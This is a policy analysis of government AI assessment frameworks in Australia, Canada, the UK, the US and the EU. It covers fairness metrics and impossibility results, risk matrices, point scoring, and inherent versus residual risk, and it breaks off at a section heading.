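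Language models have improved greatly since 2022, which makes some failures less likely. But that improvement does not show that a particular chatbot has this year's subsidy rules or can respond correctly when an applicant's household has changed.

The Australian tool only partly follows the order that Raji and colleagues wanted. Officers describe the problem, the alternatives and the benefits before they reach the ethical principles, but questions about testing come after those about fairness. If officers judge every risk to be low and a senior officer agrees, they can stop before reaching either set of questions. A harmless but useless system could therefore get through without any test results. That may be a reasonable trade-off for keeping paperwork short, although the agency still pays for the system. Twenty-one agencies volunteered to try a draft of the tool in late 2024, according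 to the Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI impact assessment tool*.

### When criteria conflict

An agency that wants to know whether its chatbot serves ethnic minorities worse than other people may have to collect data on ethnicity, which intrudes on people's privacy. The UK Government uses this kind of conflict between fairness and privacy to introduce trade-offs. Its other examples include a model that performs better but is harder to explain, and one that is easier to explain but uses more energy. Publishing how a fraud score works can also help people evade detection, a risk that the Digital Transformation Agency lists among the reasons to withhold details.

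The UK Government suggests five approaches:

- engage with affected communities to understand their values and the effects on them;
- consult legal and human rights frameworks;
- balance proportionality and necessity;
- make sure that deliberation is meaningful and inclusive;
- monitor outcomes and adjust if necessary.

Where the risk of harm and wrong answers is high, the right choice may be not to use the system. Teams should also document their trade-offs and how they made them. The Digital Transformation Agency likewise recommends that officers record how they balanced competing priorities when they defined fairness.

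This advice works fairly well for the chatbot. If the team asks what data is necessary, it may find that it does not need to record everyone's ethnicity. It could instead invite a few hundred volunteers from different groups to test the chatbot, and keep their details separate from any claim for a subsidy. This would remove most of the conflict, because the agency could check for unfairness with little loss of privacy.

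Live face recognition by the police is a harder case. Cameras scan everyone who passes, and software compares their faces with a watchlist. Supporters expect it to find dangerous people. Opponents object to the police checking thousands of passers-by who have done nothing wrong, and to errors that may affect some ethnic groups more than others.

In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that the force had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the court rejected the argument that the intrusion was out of proportion to the benefits. It considered the effect on Ed Bridges, who brought the case, to be negligible, and held that this effect did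 not carry more weight because many other people had also been scanned.

A force that had followed the British advice might have avoided some of this, because consulting the law would have pointed it towards clearer rules and a check for bias. Even after making both changes, it could still have faced the original disagreement. Consultation might show that shopkeepers want the cameras and that young men who expect to be stopped do not, but the UK Government does not tell officials whose view should prevail. Monitoring would count arrests and false matches, but it would not show how many scans of innocent people one arrest justifies. Six years after the judgment, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both Houses of Parliament, still listed face scanning in public without consent among the uses that raised human rights concerns.

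The guidance can remove conflicts that come from poor design, and it leaves a record that others can criticise, but it does not settle disputes between people who understand the facts and weigh them differently. Firm rules can settle such disputes in advance. For example, New South Wales's former policy required that AI decisions always be subject to human review, so an agency could not give up that review to save time. But a government has to choose its firm rules before it knows every case, and it can have only a few before they begin to conflict.

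### "Truth-seeking" and neutral language models

In December 2025 the US government added a criterion that none of the four lists contains. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-26-04 requires agencies to put two principles into new contracts for large language models. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

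The Office of Management and Budget presents the principles as a way to give agencies reliable models and increase public trust. There is a reasonable argument behind this. A government chatbot answers on behalf of a state that serves people of every political view. A few companies supply most of the models and give them standing instructions that users normally never see. If those instructions favoured one party, an agency could spread the bias to millions of people without knowing it.

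Vendors show compliance mainly through documents. Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores (usually called a model card), guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. If an agency wants more assurance, it can ask for the model's standing instructions, the content its filters block, any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations, and the results of bias tests. In one such test, the vendor gives the model paired prompts on political subjects, such as requests for speeches for and against stricter gun laws, and compares the answers.

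Under the OMB memorandum, agencies may ask vendors for the results of political bias tests but do not have to, so an agency can accept a model as neutral without seeing any measurement of its political bias. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias* gives the mistaken impression that every vendor has to run such tests.

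Another objection to the rule is that the Office of Management and Budget sets no threshold. If a model writes 400 words for one side of the gun debate and 300 for the other, an official cannot tell from the memorandum whether the difference matters. The two principles can also conflict. When the evidence clearly supports a claim that one party makes and the other denies, a truthful answer will look partisan to many readers. The natural reading is that an accurate answer does not count as manipulation, but officials would still have to decide which claims the evidence supports.

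Critics can also point to the title of the executive order behind the memorandum, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The title may make vendors worry much more about answers that seem left-wing than about those that seem right-wing, and adjust their models accordingly. This could affect work on fairness. The UK Government warns that language models may show gender bias when they describe jobs, and tells teams to correct any bias they find. An American vendor that instructed its model to avoid such stereotypes might have to argue that the instruction serves accuracy, not ideology. Showing the instruction to users would probably help, since the neutrality principle allows judgments that users can readily see.

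The disclosure requests are easier to defend than the neutrality standard. Whatever its view of "woke" AI, an agency has good reason to know what instructions a model follows and whether a reseller has altered them. The standard matters more once a dispute begins. The Department of Energy (2026) says agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models, and the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to write the relevant requirements into contracts as conditions of eligibility and payment. An agency can then terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The two sides would have to argue about particular answers, because neither principle sets a score that the vendor could have met in advance.

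## Turning a principle into a test: the case of fairness

To test a system for fairness, someone first has to turn the principle into a question about the system, then choose a measure that answers the question, and finally set a threshold that separates a pass from a fail. For a model that flags benefit claims for fraud investigation, the four steps might look like this:

- principle: the model must treat people fairly;
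- question: does it wrongly flag innocent people more often in some groups than in others?
- measure: the percentage of innocent claimants in each group whom the model flags;
- threshold: the percentages for any two groups may differ by no more than two points.

Two officials who accept all four lines and look at the same test results will reach the same verdict, but they may disagree if they have only the principle and the question.

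### Where three frameworks stop

Canada's framework requires departments to answer questions about fairness but does not specify a test for it. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the questions cover how the algorithm uses protected characteristics, how the system performs for clients with different identities, and what departments are doing to reduce bias. Its directive also requires departments to develop processes, before launch, for testing the data and the model for "unintended biases", but that clause does not say how to measure them. One department could compare error rates between groups while another checked only that its training data included enough people from each.

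The UK Government suggests ways to measure fairness. For systems that flag fraudulent claims, it advises that equal error rates between groups may be most relevant. For systems that give access to something, such as research grants, proportional access may matter more. It also describes demographic parity, under which the same proportion of every group gets a given result, and equalised odds, which compares rates of correct and incorrect flags across groups. Teams make the final choice of measure, and the government sets no threshold. A team can therefore decide that a gap of three points is too small to count as bias, which weakens the rule that teams must reduce any bias they identify.

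Australian officers should work through all four steps, but they decide nearly all the content themselves. The Digital Transformation Agency advises them to define fairness for their use case, choose metrics that fit the definition, and set "clear and measurable acceptance criteria". They should also plan how to monitor the metrics and what to do if the system misses its thresholds, including switching it off. Under *Statement 6* of the Digital Transformation Agency's AI technical standard, each government agency also writes its own plan for managing bias. An agency could allow a gap of 20 points between groups and still have set a threshold, as advised.

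Governments have a reason not to set one fairness threshold for every system, since a gap between groups that hardly matters in a chatbot's tone could be serious in a fraud model. But that does not justify letting the team that wants the system choose the test.

### Precision, recall and the false positive rate

A fraud model can flag a person who has committed fraud (a true positive, TP) or an innocent person (a false positive, FP). It can also pass over an innocent person (a true negative, TN) or a fraudulent one (a false negative, FN). Three common measures combine these counts:

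- Precision is the share of flagged people who have committed fraud, TP/(TP + FP). It is also known as positive predictive value, or PPV.
- Recall is the share of fraudulent people whom the model flags, TP/(TP + FN). It is also known as the true positive rate, or TPR.
- The false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of innocent people whom the model flags, FP/(FP + TN).

Suppose an agency applies a model to two groups of 1,000 people each. The true fraud rate is 20% in the first group and 10% in the second, and the model has precision and recall of 50% in both.

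| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who committed fraud | 200 | 100 |
| Innocent people | 800 | 900 |
| People the model flags | 200 | 100 |
| Fraudulent people flagged (TP) | 100 | 50 |
| Innocent people flagged (FP) | 100 | 50 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 5.6% |

Half of the flags in each group are correct, and a fraudulent person has the same chance of getting caught in either group. Yet an innocent person in the first group is 2.25 times as likely to face an investigation as one in the second.

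The gap follows from the definitions. Let p be the share of people in a group of N who commit fraud. The model catches TPR × p × N of them, which is TP. Rearranging the formula for precision gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV. The group has (1 − p) × N innocent people, and dividing FP by that number gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 0.25 × 1 × 0.5, or 12.5%, for the first group and 0.111 × 1 × 0.5, or 5.6%, for the second. When precision and recall are the same in both groups, only p/(1 − p) differs, so the false positive rates have to differ too.

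The agency can close this gap in false positive rates only by creating one in recall or precision. It could flag fewer people in the first group until the false positive rate there fell to 5.6%. If precision stayed at 50%, recall would drop to 22%, and the model would catch 44 of the 200 fraudulent people instead of 100. If a better model kept recall at 50%, precision in the first group would be 69%, and investigators would have reason to take flags in that group more seriously.

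### The impossibility results

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this relation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A shorter 2016 version of the paper gives false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. COMPAS also missed 28% of the Black defendants who reoffended and 48% of the white ones.

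Chouldechova proved that if a model's precision is the same in two groups but the underlying rate differs, its false positive rate and false negative rate (1 − recall) cannot both be equal across the groups. The proof assumes that precision is strictly between 0 and 100%. If every flag were correct, the model would flag no innocent people in either group, and all three measures could be equal across the groups.

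Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. Applied to fraud, their three conditions are:

- calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 30%, 30% have committed fraud;
- balance for the negative class: innocent people have the same average score in both groups;
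- balance for the positive class: fraudulent people have the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if perfect prediction is possible or both groups have the same underlying rate. Even with equal rates, the simplest method that qualifies gives everyone the same score, which would not help an agency choose whom to investigate. Relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much, because scores can come close to meeting all three only when prediction is nearly perfect or the rates are nearly equal.

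The theorem covers scores given by people as well as by software, so an agency cannot avoid the conflict by returning to human investigators. Hiding each person's group from the model does not avoid it either, because the scoring rule in the theorem never uses that information.

Some models can still be less unfair than others under these results. If precision in the fraud example rose to 90% and recall stayed at 50%, the false positive rates would fall to 1.4% and 0.6%. The gap would shrink from about seven percentage points to less than one, but innocent people in the first group would still be 2.25 times as likely to be flagged as those in the second. The improved model would pass a test that allows a gap of up to two percentage points, but fail one that bars any group's rate from being more than double another's. Setting a threshold therefore includes deciding whether to measure the difference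 or the ratio.

### Who chooses the measure, and how

An assessor cannot say whether the fraud model is fair until someone with authority has chosen a measure of fairness. The model passes on precision and recall but fails on the false positive rate, and all three results are correct. A team that chooses after seeing the results can probably find a measure that its model passes, so an accountable official should choose the measure in writing before the test. Amsterdam faced this choice with a model for screening welfare applications. The mathematics does not determine which measure to use. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately recommend no way of resolving the conflict between measures, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

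The official could start by asking who the model's errors harm. An innocent claimant may lose money while investigators check a flag. Chouldechova showed that, under a simple policy that gives everyone rated high-risk the same extra penalty, the difference in average penalty between innocent people in two groups equals the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If each flag delays payment by 30 days, innocent people wait an average of 3.75 extra days in the first group and 1.67 in the second. This is a strong argument for comparing false positive rates. When a flag brings help, such as a call from an adviser, errors harm the people the model misses, so recall matters more.

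However, errors usually harm more than one set of people. Missed fraud costs taxpayers money, and people disagree about how to weigh that against wrongly investigating someone. In criminal justice, estimates cited by Chouldechova put the cost of missing a reoffender at 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false alarm. Equal error rates for two large groups can also hide differences within them, so someone has to decide how finely to divide the groups. Chouldechova found that among defendants charged only with misdemeanours, the least serious category of crime, the racial gap in false positives persisted across people with similar criminal records.

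Another option is to rely on the law. The Digital Transformation Agency and the UK Government both tell teams to comply with anti-discrimination law, which has an authority that a project team lacks. But neither translates the law into a particular metric, and doing so is risky. Kaye describes attempts to remove bias by simplifying legal concepts such as disparate impact (a disproportionate burden on one group) and taking them out of context as flawed. A court may consider whether a disadvantage is justified, which a ratio cannot show. The law also protects listed characteristics such as age, disability and race, so it may offer little help if a model wrongly flags renters more often than homeowners.

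The Digital Transformation Agency recommends consulting experts and affected people about the value judgements involved. An agency might learn that claimants mind an interview much less than a stopped payment, and decide to keep paying people during investigations. But consultation can produce incompatible answers, as it might over police face recognition. Beresford, in a thesis on reducing algorithmic bias in the UK civil service, notes that civil servants may have to consider diverse and conflicting public views, often under pressure to produce results quickly.

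The best way to choose a fairness measure is probably to start with who bears the error, as long as the law limits the options and affected people can challenge the choice. For fraud flags that lead to a penalty, this favours the false positive rate. A central body could make that rate the default measure for all such systems, set a threshold, and require any agency that departs from either to publish its reasons. The British advice on error rates moves in this direction, but each team is free to ignore it.

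### The data that the test needs

To calculate a false positive rate for each group, an agency has to know which group each person belongs to and which people were innocent, and often it knows neither.

A benefits agency may never have asked claimants about their ethnicity, and privacy law may limit its ability to start. Australian agencies need consent to collect sensitive personal information unless an exception applies. The UK Government warns that consent is rarely a valid legal basis in public services, because people who need a benefit have no real choice.

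The agency could use a proxy, meaning data that correlates with the characteristic, such as a postcode that indicates likely ethnicity. The UK Government accepts this for monitoring when direct data does not exist, but proxies can hide part of the gap between groups. Suppose that, in the fraud example, postcodes put a fifth of each group into the wrong group. The measured false positive rates would be about 11% and 7%, so the gap would appear to be four points instead of seven. Broad categories can also hide differences, as when figures for "White" people mask what happens to Gypsy, Roma and Traveller communities.

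Small groups make the test unreliable even when the labels are right. If a test includes only 40 innocent members of a group, each additional flag raises the group's false positive rate by 2.5 points, which is more than the two-point gap the threshold allows.

It can be even harder to establish who was innocent, because an agency normally learns this only about people it has investigated. If investigators have concentrated on the first group for years, the records may show more fraud there even when both groups commit fraud at the same rate. The agency could check a random sample of claims, including ones the model did not flag, but this costs money and means investigating people nobody suspects.

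Where data is limited, the Digital Transformation Agency suggests testing with diverse users and asking experts to review the system. These methods can reveal a confusing form or an offensive answer, but are unlikely to show that a model flags 12.5% of innocent people in one group and 5.6% in another.

### What EU law has allowed since July 2026

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, health and political opinions. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. A public body that has bought a fraud model can therefore use claimants' ethnicity to test it, provided the use is strictly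 necessary and the possible bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The legislators give the example of software that scores applications for public permits and licences.

The body must also meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and state-of-the-art measures such as pseudonymisation protect it;
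- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls;
- no other party receives or gains access to the data;
- the body deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have been enough.

The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies had recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clear scope and robust safeguards.

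Some of these protections could make testing harder. An agency may struggle to have an outside auditor repeat its test if no other party is allowed to see the data. An agency that deletes the data after correcting a bias may have to collect it again to check whether the bias has returned.

The European Union does not require the newly covered organisations to test for bias, and its permission to use sensitive data is of little immediate use to an agency that holds no data on ethnicity. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias, a duty that applies from December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act, such as essential public services. The new article on sensitive data does not specify which measure of fairness to use or how large a gap is acceptable.

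## How answers become a risk level

A completed assessment form can contain more than a hundred answers, on topics from data sources to appeals. Governments reduce these answers to one risk level, which determines the safeguards a use needs and who must approve it. Canada adds up points. The Australian federal government combines the likelihood of each harm with its consequence, and New South Wales applies a set of rules to the answers and then calculates a score. The United States and the European Union mostly check whether the system's purpose is on a list.

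Similar uses can receive different risk levels. The NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence assurance framework* (2022) gave a public-facing chatbot as an example of midrange risk. Under the method that replaced it, the NSW Government counts a public chatbot that helps people apply for services as high risk. The difference may reflect changes in chatbots since 2022 as well as the change in method.

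### Adding points: Canada

Canada's questionnaire has 65 questions about risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives more points to answers that suggest more risk, up to a total of 169.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

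Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, or steps that reduce the risks, such as consulting people, checking data quality and keeping an audit trail. If a department earns at least 80% of these points, the tool deducts 15% from the system's risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. A system that scores up to 25% is in Level I, where automating the decision has little or no impact. Level II goes up to 50% and Level III up to 75%. Systems that score higher are in Level IV, where the impact is very high.

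Suppose a system has a risk score of 90, which is 53% of 169 and puts it in Level III. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, the department needs 62 mitigation points to get the deduction. The deduction lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, which moves the system to Level II.

One mitigation point can therefore change the type of peer review a system needs and how much people must be involved in its decisions. Other points don't affect the level, so a department gains nothing by going from 40 mitigation points to 55, or from 62 to 77. The deduction can lower a system by only one level. A system with all 169 risk points would still score 85% after the deduction and stay in Level IV.

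When a tool adds points, low scores in some areas can offset high scores in others. A system with full marks for decision and impact and none elsewhere would have 60 points out of 169 (36%) and reach only Level II, even though it got the worst possible score on every question about its effects. A system with full marks in the other four areas and none for decision or impact would have 109 points (64%) and reach Level III.

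Both cases are artificial, because a system that seriously affects people's rights will almost certainly use personal data and may serve disadvantaged groups, so it would collect points in other areas too. But the examples show that the level reflects both how much harm a system could do and how sensitive or complicated the project is. No single area is worth enough points to take a system above Level II. The largest, data, makes up 33% of the total, slightly more than impact.

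When a framework adds points, anyone with the answers and the weights can repeat the calculation, and several moderate concerns can together produce a high level. A government could keep these advantages and add a minimum level for some systems, for example by putting any system that can cause irreversible harm to health in Level III or above, whatever its total.

### Likelihood and consequence: the Australian federal tool

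Australian federal officers rate eight risks separately. These include unfair discrimination, barriers to government services, privacy problems and damage to public confidence. For each one, the officer judges how likely the harm is and how serious it would be, then finds the rating in a table known as a risk matrix. The Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Threshold assessment*, part of the draft tool that agencies tried in late 2024, contains this matrix:

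| Consequence | Rare | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Almost certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Medium | High | High | High | High |
| Major | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Minor | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Insignificant | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

The Digital Transformation Agency's current guidance describes each level of consequence. Discrimination is "minor" if it affects a small number of people in fairly isolated cases, "moderate" if it causes noticeable harm to certain people or groups, and "severe" if it is pervasive and does severe harm across much of the population. The description of "severe" damage to public confidence includes a minister losing trust in the agency.

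The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating, so a chatbot with a high risk of discrimination is high-risk however well it protects privacy. This rule avoids the offsetting that can happen in Canada, but it gives a use with eight medium risks the same overall rating as a use with only one.

If every risk is low, the assessing officer can recommend ending the assessment there. If any risk is medium or high, the officer must complete the full assessment, change the use's scope or function so that every risk is low, or abandon the use. If any risk is high, a governance body also becomes involved. The draft tool had a ninth risk, that AI would influence decisions affecting people. The current tool omits it, although agencies consider influence on administrative decisions when they check whether a use is in scope.

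#### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made the best-known criticism of this method in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox showed that matrices can put very different risks in the same category and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. When more frequent problems tend to be less serious, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones.

The Australian matrix can give a higher risk rating to the system that would do less harm on average. Suppose, for illustration, that "possible" means a 25% to 50% chance in a year and "likely" means 50% to 90%. Suppose also that a "moderate" failure wrongly stops payments to between 100 and 1,000 people, and a "major" one to between 1,000 and 10,000. One system has an 85% chance of wrongly stopping payments to 900 people, so on average it would harm 765. Another has a 30% chance of wrongly stopping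 payments to 1,100 people, an average of 330. The matrix rates the first system medium and the second high.

A government might accept that result because it wants to give large failures more weight than an average does. The matrix also has a limited role in the federal tool, where it mainly determines whether officers must look further. Both systems would get a full assessment, so the reversal would affect only whether a governance body gets involved.

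But reversals can also happen between low and medium, where the assessment may stop. If "insignificant" means harming fewer than 10 people and "minor" means harming 10 to 100, a 95% chance of harming five people would be rated medium, while an "unlikely" 20% chance of harming 90 people would be rated low, even though it would harm nearly four times as many people on average.

Another defence of the matrix is that better numbers often don't exist. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a new chatbot will discourage eligible people from applying, and if a form required one, officers would probably guess. Cox advised using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements behind them; he did not call for a ban. The Digital Transformation Agency asks officers to explain every rating and record their main assumptions. If someone reviews the assessment, they can use those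 explanations to challenge a bad rating.

### Rules and scores together: New South Wales

Under the 2022 framework in New South Wales, project teams rated their own risks on a five-point scale from very low to very high. The framework's examples included an automated door (low), a red-light camera (midrange) and an autonomous review of benefits eligibility (very high). Digital NSW wanted a less subjective method, in which staff answer questions and a tool works out the risk level. The state announced the replacement in February 2026.

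Data61, the data science arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, helped refine and test the state's new tool. CSIRO's *Building trust in government AI* explains that the state had already moved away from multiplying likelihood by impact when Data61 joined the work. The tool starts with 16 questions about the use and has a list of 32 critical uses, such as health diagnosis. It then shows staff only the relevant questions from a bank of 349 more detailed ones.

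CSIRO separates two sources of risk. Intrinsic risks exist whether AI, ordinary software or a person does the task. They depend on the purpose and field of the work, whether harm could be irreversible, and how vulnerable the affected people are. Design risks come from choices about the system. CSIRO groups them under seven headings:

- autonomy and the ability of people to override the system;
- the sensitivity and processing of data;
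- how easily people can get errors corrected;
- the maturity of the system;
- control and transparency;
- security and the operating environment;
- how directly the system's output determines a decision.

A family in need might miss out on a subsidy because the housing chatbot gave them wrong advice. This is an intrinsic risk, since a person on the phone could make the same mistake. Letting the chatbot tell people that they don't qualify, with no way to reach a member of staff, is a design risk. CSIRO separates the two so that housing experts can consider whether the agency should use AI for this at all, while technical staff work on making the design safer.

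Digital NSW says the 16 questions measure "intrinsic risk", but they cover autonomy and data, which CSIRO treats as design matters.

The tool processes the answers in four layers:

1. The intrinsic-risk layer makes a use high-risk by default if it inherently involves health, safety or fundamental rights, or if harm could be irreversible.
2. The pattern-matching layer looks for dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data in a system that offers no redress.
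3. The safety-net layer looks for high risks that the first two layers may have missed, and for new patterns of design risk.
4. The scoring layer adds up a total and compares it with the earlier results. A mismatch indicates an unusual case.

This design deals with the main weakness of adding points. A rule raises the level when there is a serious threat to someone's health, so good scores for data security can't offset it. The score can still identify a use with many moderate problems. But the design is more complex. An outsider can check Canada's addition with a calculator but would need the full set of rules to check a result from New South Wales. Because several layers can each flag a use, the design will also tend to flag more harmless ones, and CSIRO does not report how often this happens.

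CSIRO also asked about the conditions that create risk instead of asking "Have you used X safeguard?" A team therefore can't lower its result just by ticking off safeguards, the way a Canadian department can with enough mitigation points.

#### What the validation can show

CSIRO reports testing the logic on more than 2,400 AI use cases. Twenty were reference cases, which the testers already regarded as high, medium or low risk. These reference cases came from real uses in the state government, examples in the EU's AI Act and records of past incidents. According to CSIRO, the logic consistently identified high-risk cases and matched the expected results.

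The test results are useful evidence that the rules work as their designers intended. A test on thousands of cases can reveal rules that contradict each other or a threshold that puts nearly everything in one category. The reference cases are also a partial check against outside judgements, since legislators chose some of them and others come from real failures.

Twenty cases are too few to estimate an error rate. A tool that got one case in ten wrong would have about a 12% chance of getting all 20 randomly chosen cases right. CSIRO gives no error rates and does not say whether the team adjusted the rules using the same cases it later tested them on. The other cases cannot show accuracy unless someone independently decided the right level for each. The 2,400 cases also do not fully test the logic. If all 16 opening questions have yes-or-no answers, there are 65,536 possible combinations,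 although many would never occur in practice.

Testing the logic also assumes that staff enter the right answers. If an officer doesn't realise that a chatbot stores what people type, the tool will apply its rules correctly to a false description of the chatbot. To find out whether the levels predict harm, the state would have to follow systems after launch and compare complaints, errors and injuries across low-, medium- and high-risk uses, which CSIRO's validation did not attempt.

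#### How much time the redesign saves

Official figures for the time saved differ. Digital NSW reports a fall from more than 40 hours to 15 minutes, while the NSW Government reports a fall "from days to less than 30 minutes". Both overstate the saving for risky uses, because the shorter time covers only the opening questions. A team with a high result still has to complete the detailed part and arrange any privacy, security or legal reviews. Most of the time saved is therefore on low-risk uses, as the state intended.

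Some systems will keep the ratings their own teams gave them. The technology news site iTnews reported in *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* that agencies won't have to reassess existing systems if their scope, risk and features haven't changed greatly.

### Looking up the purpose: the US and the EU

In the United States and the European Union, a system's risk level depends largely on whether its purpose is on a list of uses presumed to be high-impact (US) or high-risk (EU). Nobody has to estimate a probability or add up points. Two agencies that use fraud scores to decide who gets a benefit should both find that purpose on the list, even if one is much more optimistic about its software.

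A list also makes it harder to offset serious effects with good management. Under the AI Act, a system that scores benefit claimants stays in the high-risk class even if its provider has excellent data security. The duties for that class still apply, and good security is one way of meeting them.

A list of uses takes little account of scale. An American agency must apply the same minimum practices to a fraud score that affects 500 people a year as to one that affects 5 million, as long as each is a principal basis for decisions. Canada's four levels allow more gradual requirements. A list can also become outdated. The American memorandum partly avoids this because its general definition of high-impact AI also covers unlisted purposes. In Europe, apart from AI in certain regulated products, a harmful use missing from the list stays outside the high-risk class until someone amends the list.

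Officials still have to judge borderline cases, such as summaries of case files. New South Wales combines its list of 32 critical uses with questions and a score, so that it doesn't rely entirely on the list.

### When the team doesn't know the answer

Teams often begin an assessment before they have chosen a supplier or tested anything, so they can't answer every question. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know an answer. Departments therefore get no credit for safeguards they can't confirm, but the rule is lenient on risk questions, because it gives an unknown risk the lowest available score.

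Suppose the team can't yet answer some questions about data that account for 6 of the 90 points in the earlier example. The score drops to 84, or 50%, so the department's lack of knowledge about its system moves it from Level III to Level II.

Canada requires a second assessment before the system goes into production, when the team should know more about it. But the first result guides which safeguards and consultations the department plans while it builds the system. If the second assessment raises the system to Level III, the department may have to add safeguards and consultations when changes are more expensive.

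In the Australian Capital Territory, the region around Canberra, the government's *ACT AI Assurance Framework* (2025) requires a team that proceeds without answering a question to treat it as a midrange risk, start with a pilot, watch closely for harm and set up controls. New South Wales had the same rule in 2022. It also required a central review of any project that still had a midrange risk after safeguards, so one unanswered question could trigger a review.

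Treating unknowns as midrange is a better rule for risk questions than Canada's because it gives a team a reason to find out the answer. But midrange may still be well below the true risk, for example when nobody knows how often a system wrongly stops people's payments. The Digital Transformation Agency is more cautious and tells officers to choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree.

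All these rules depend on officers recognising what they don't know. Agencies that tried the federal draft reported that assessing officers sometimes "don't know what they don't know", according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*. An officer who has never heard of language models inventing facts won't mark that risk as uncertain. Fixed questions about how a system works can help by raising problems the officer might not think of.

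### Before or after safeguards

The Digital Transformation Agency defines inherent risk as the risk before an agency adds new safeguards, with only its standard ones in place. Residual risk is what remains once the new safeguards are added. Some governments use inherent risk to decide which projects need closer review, and others use residual risk.

| Framework | Risk that counts | What it leads to |
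|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, 2022 | Residual | Central review at midrange or above |
| New South Wales, 2026 | Inherent | Review committee at high or critical |
| Australian federal draft, 2024 | Residual | Full assessment at medium or above |
| Australian federal tool, 2025 | Inherent | Full assessment at medium or above |
| Australian Capital Territory, 2025 | Residual | Highest rating determines the next steps; every project goes to an advisory group |
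| Canada, 2026 | Inherent, less 15% for strong mitigation | Requirements for that level |

Suppose the housing agency rates the harm from its chatbot giving wrong advice about eligibility as "likely" and "major", so the inherent risk is high. The team then plans to have staff check conversations every day, and decides that this makes the harm "unlikely" and "minor", so the residual risk is low. Under the federal draft, the assessment could have ended there, without anyone having to show that the agency had enough staff to check the conversations or that they could spot wrong advice in time. Under the current tool, the high inherent rating leads to a full assessment, in which the team must list the safeguards and explain how they reduced the risk.

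The main argument for using inherent risk is that safeguards may not work as described, and the decision to review a project shouldn't assume that they do. The Digital Transformation Agency also found that the residual ratings in its draft made "subjective or inconsistent ratings" more likely, because officers had to judge a risk and the effect of its safeguards at the same time. When the agency's survey asked whether any sections were particularly challenging, 43% of responses mentioned the risk assessment.

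Supporters of residual ratings can argue that reviewers should spend their time where danger remains. A well-tested system with strong safeguards may need less attention than a new one with none, even if both do the same job. Ratings that ignore safeguards also give teams less reason to add them early. Under the current federal tool, a team can change the scope or function of a use and rate it again, which partly addresses these concerns. The draft also let teams get a low rating by changing the risk controls, but the current version does not. The housing agency can therefore lower its chatbot's rating by stopping it from discussing eligibility, but not by promising to supervise it.

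Inherent risk is the better basis for deciding whether to review a project, because reviewers can then check the safeguards. Residual risk is more useful after the review, when a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The federal tool now uses them in this order. But its definition of inherent risk leaves some room for argument because it takes standard controls into account. A team could start with a lower rating by describing human checking as standard practice in its office.

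The federal trial can't show how many projects a residual rating wrongly let through. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* records 43 assessments, of which 22 ended at the first stage and only two produced a high rating. Most of the uses were simple and at an early stage, which may explain the low ratings. But the agency also thought staff who knew little about AI risks might have rated some riskier uses as low, which would have kept those uses from reaching the longer assessment.

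### Whether two assessors would agree

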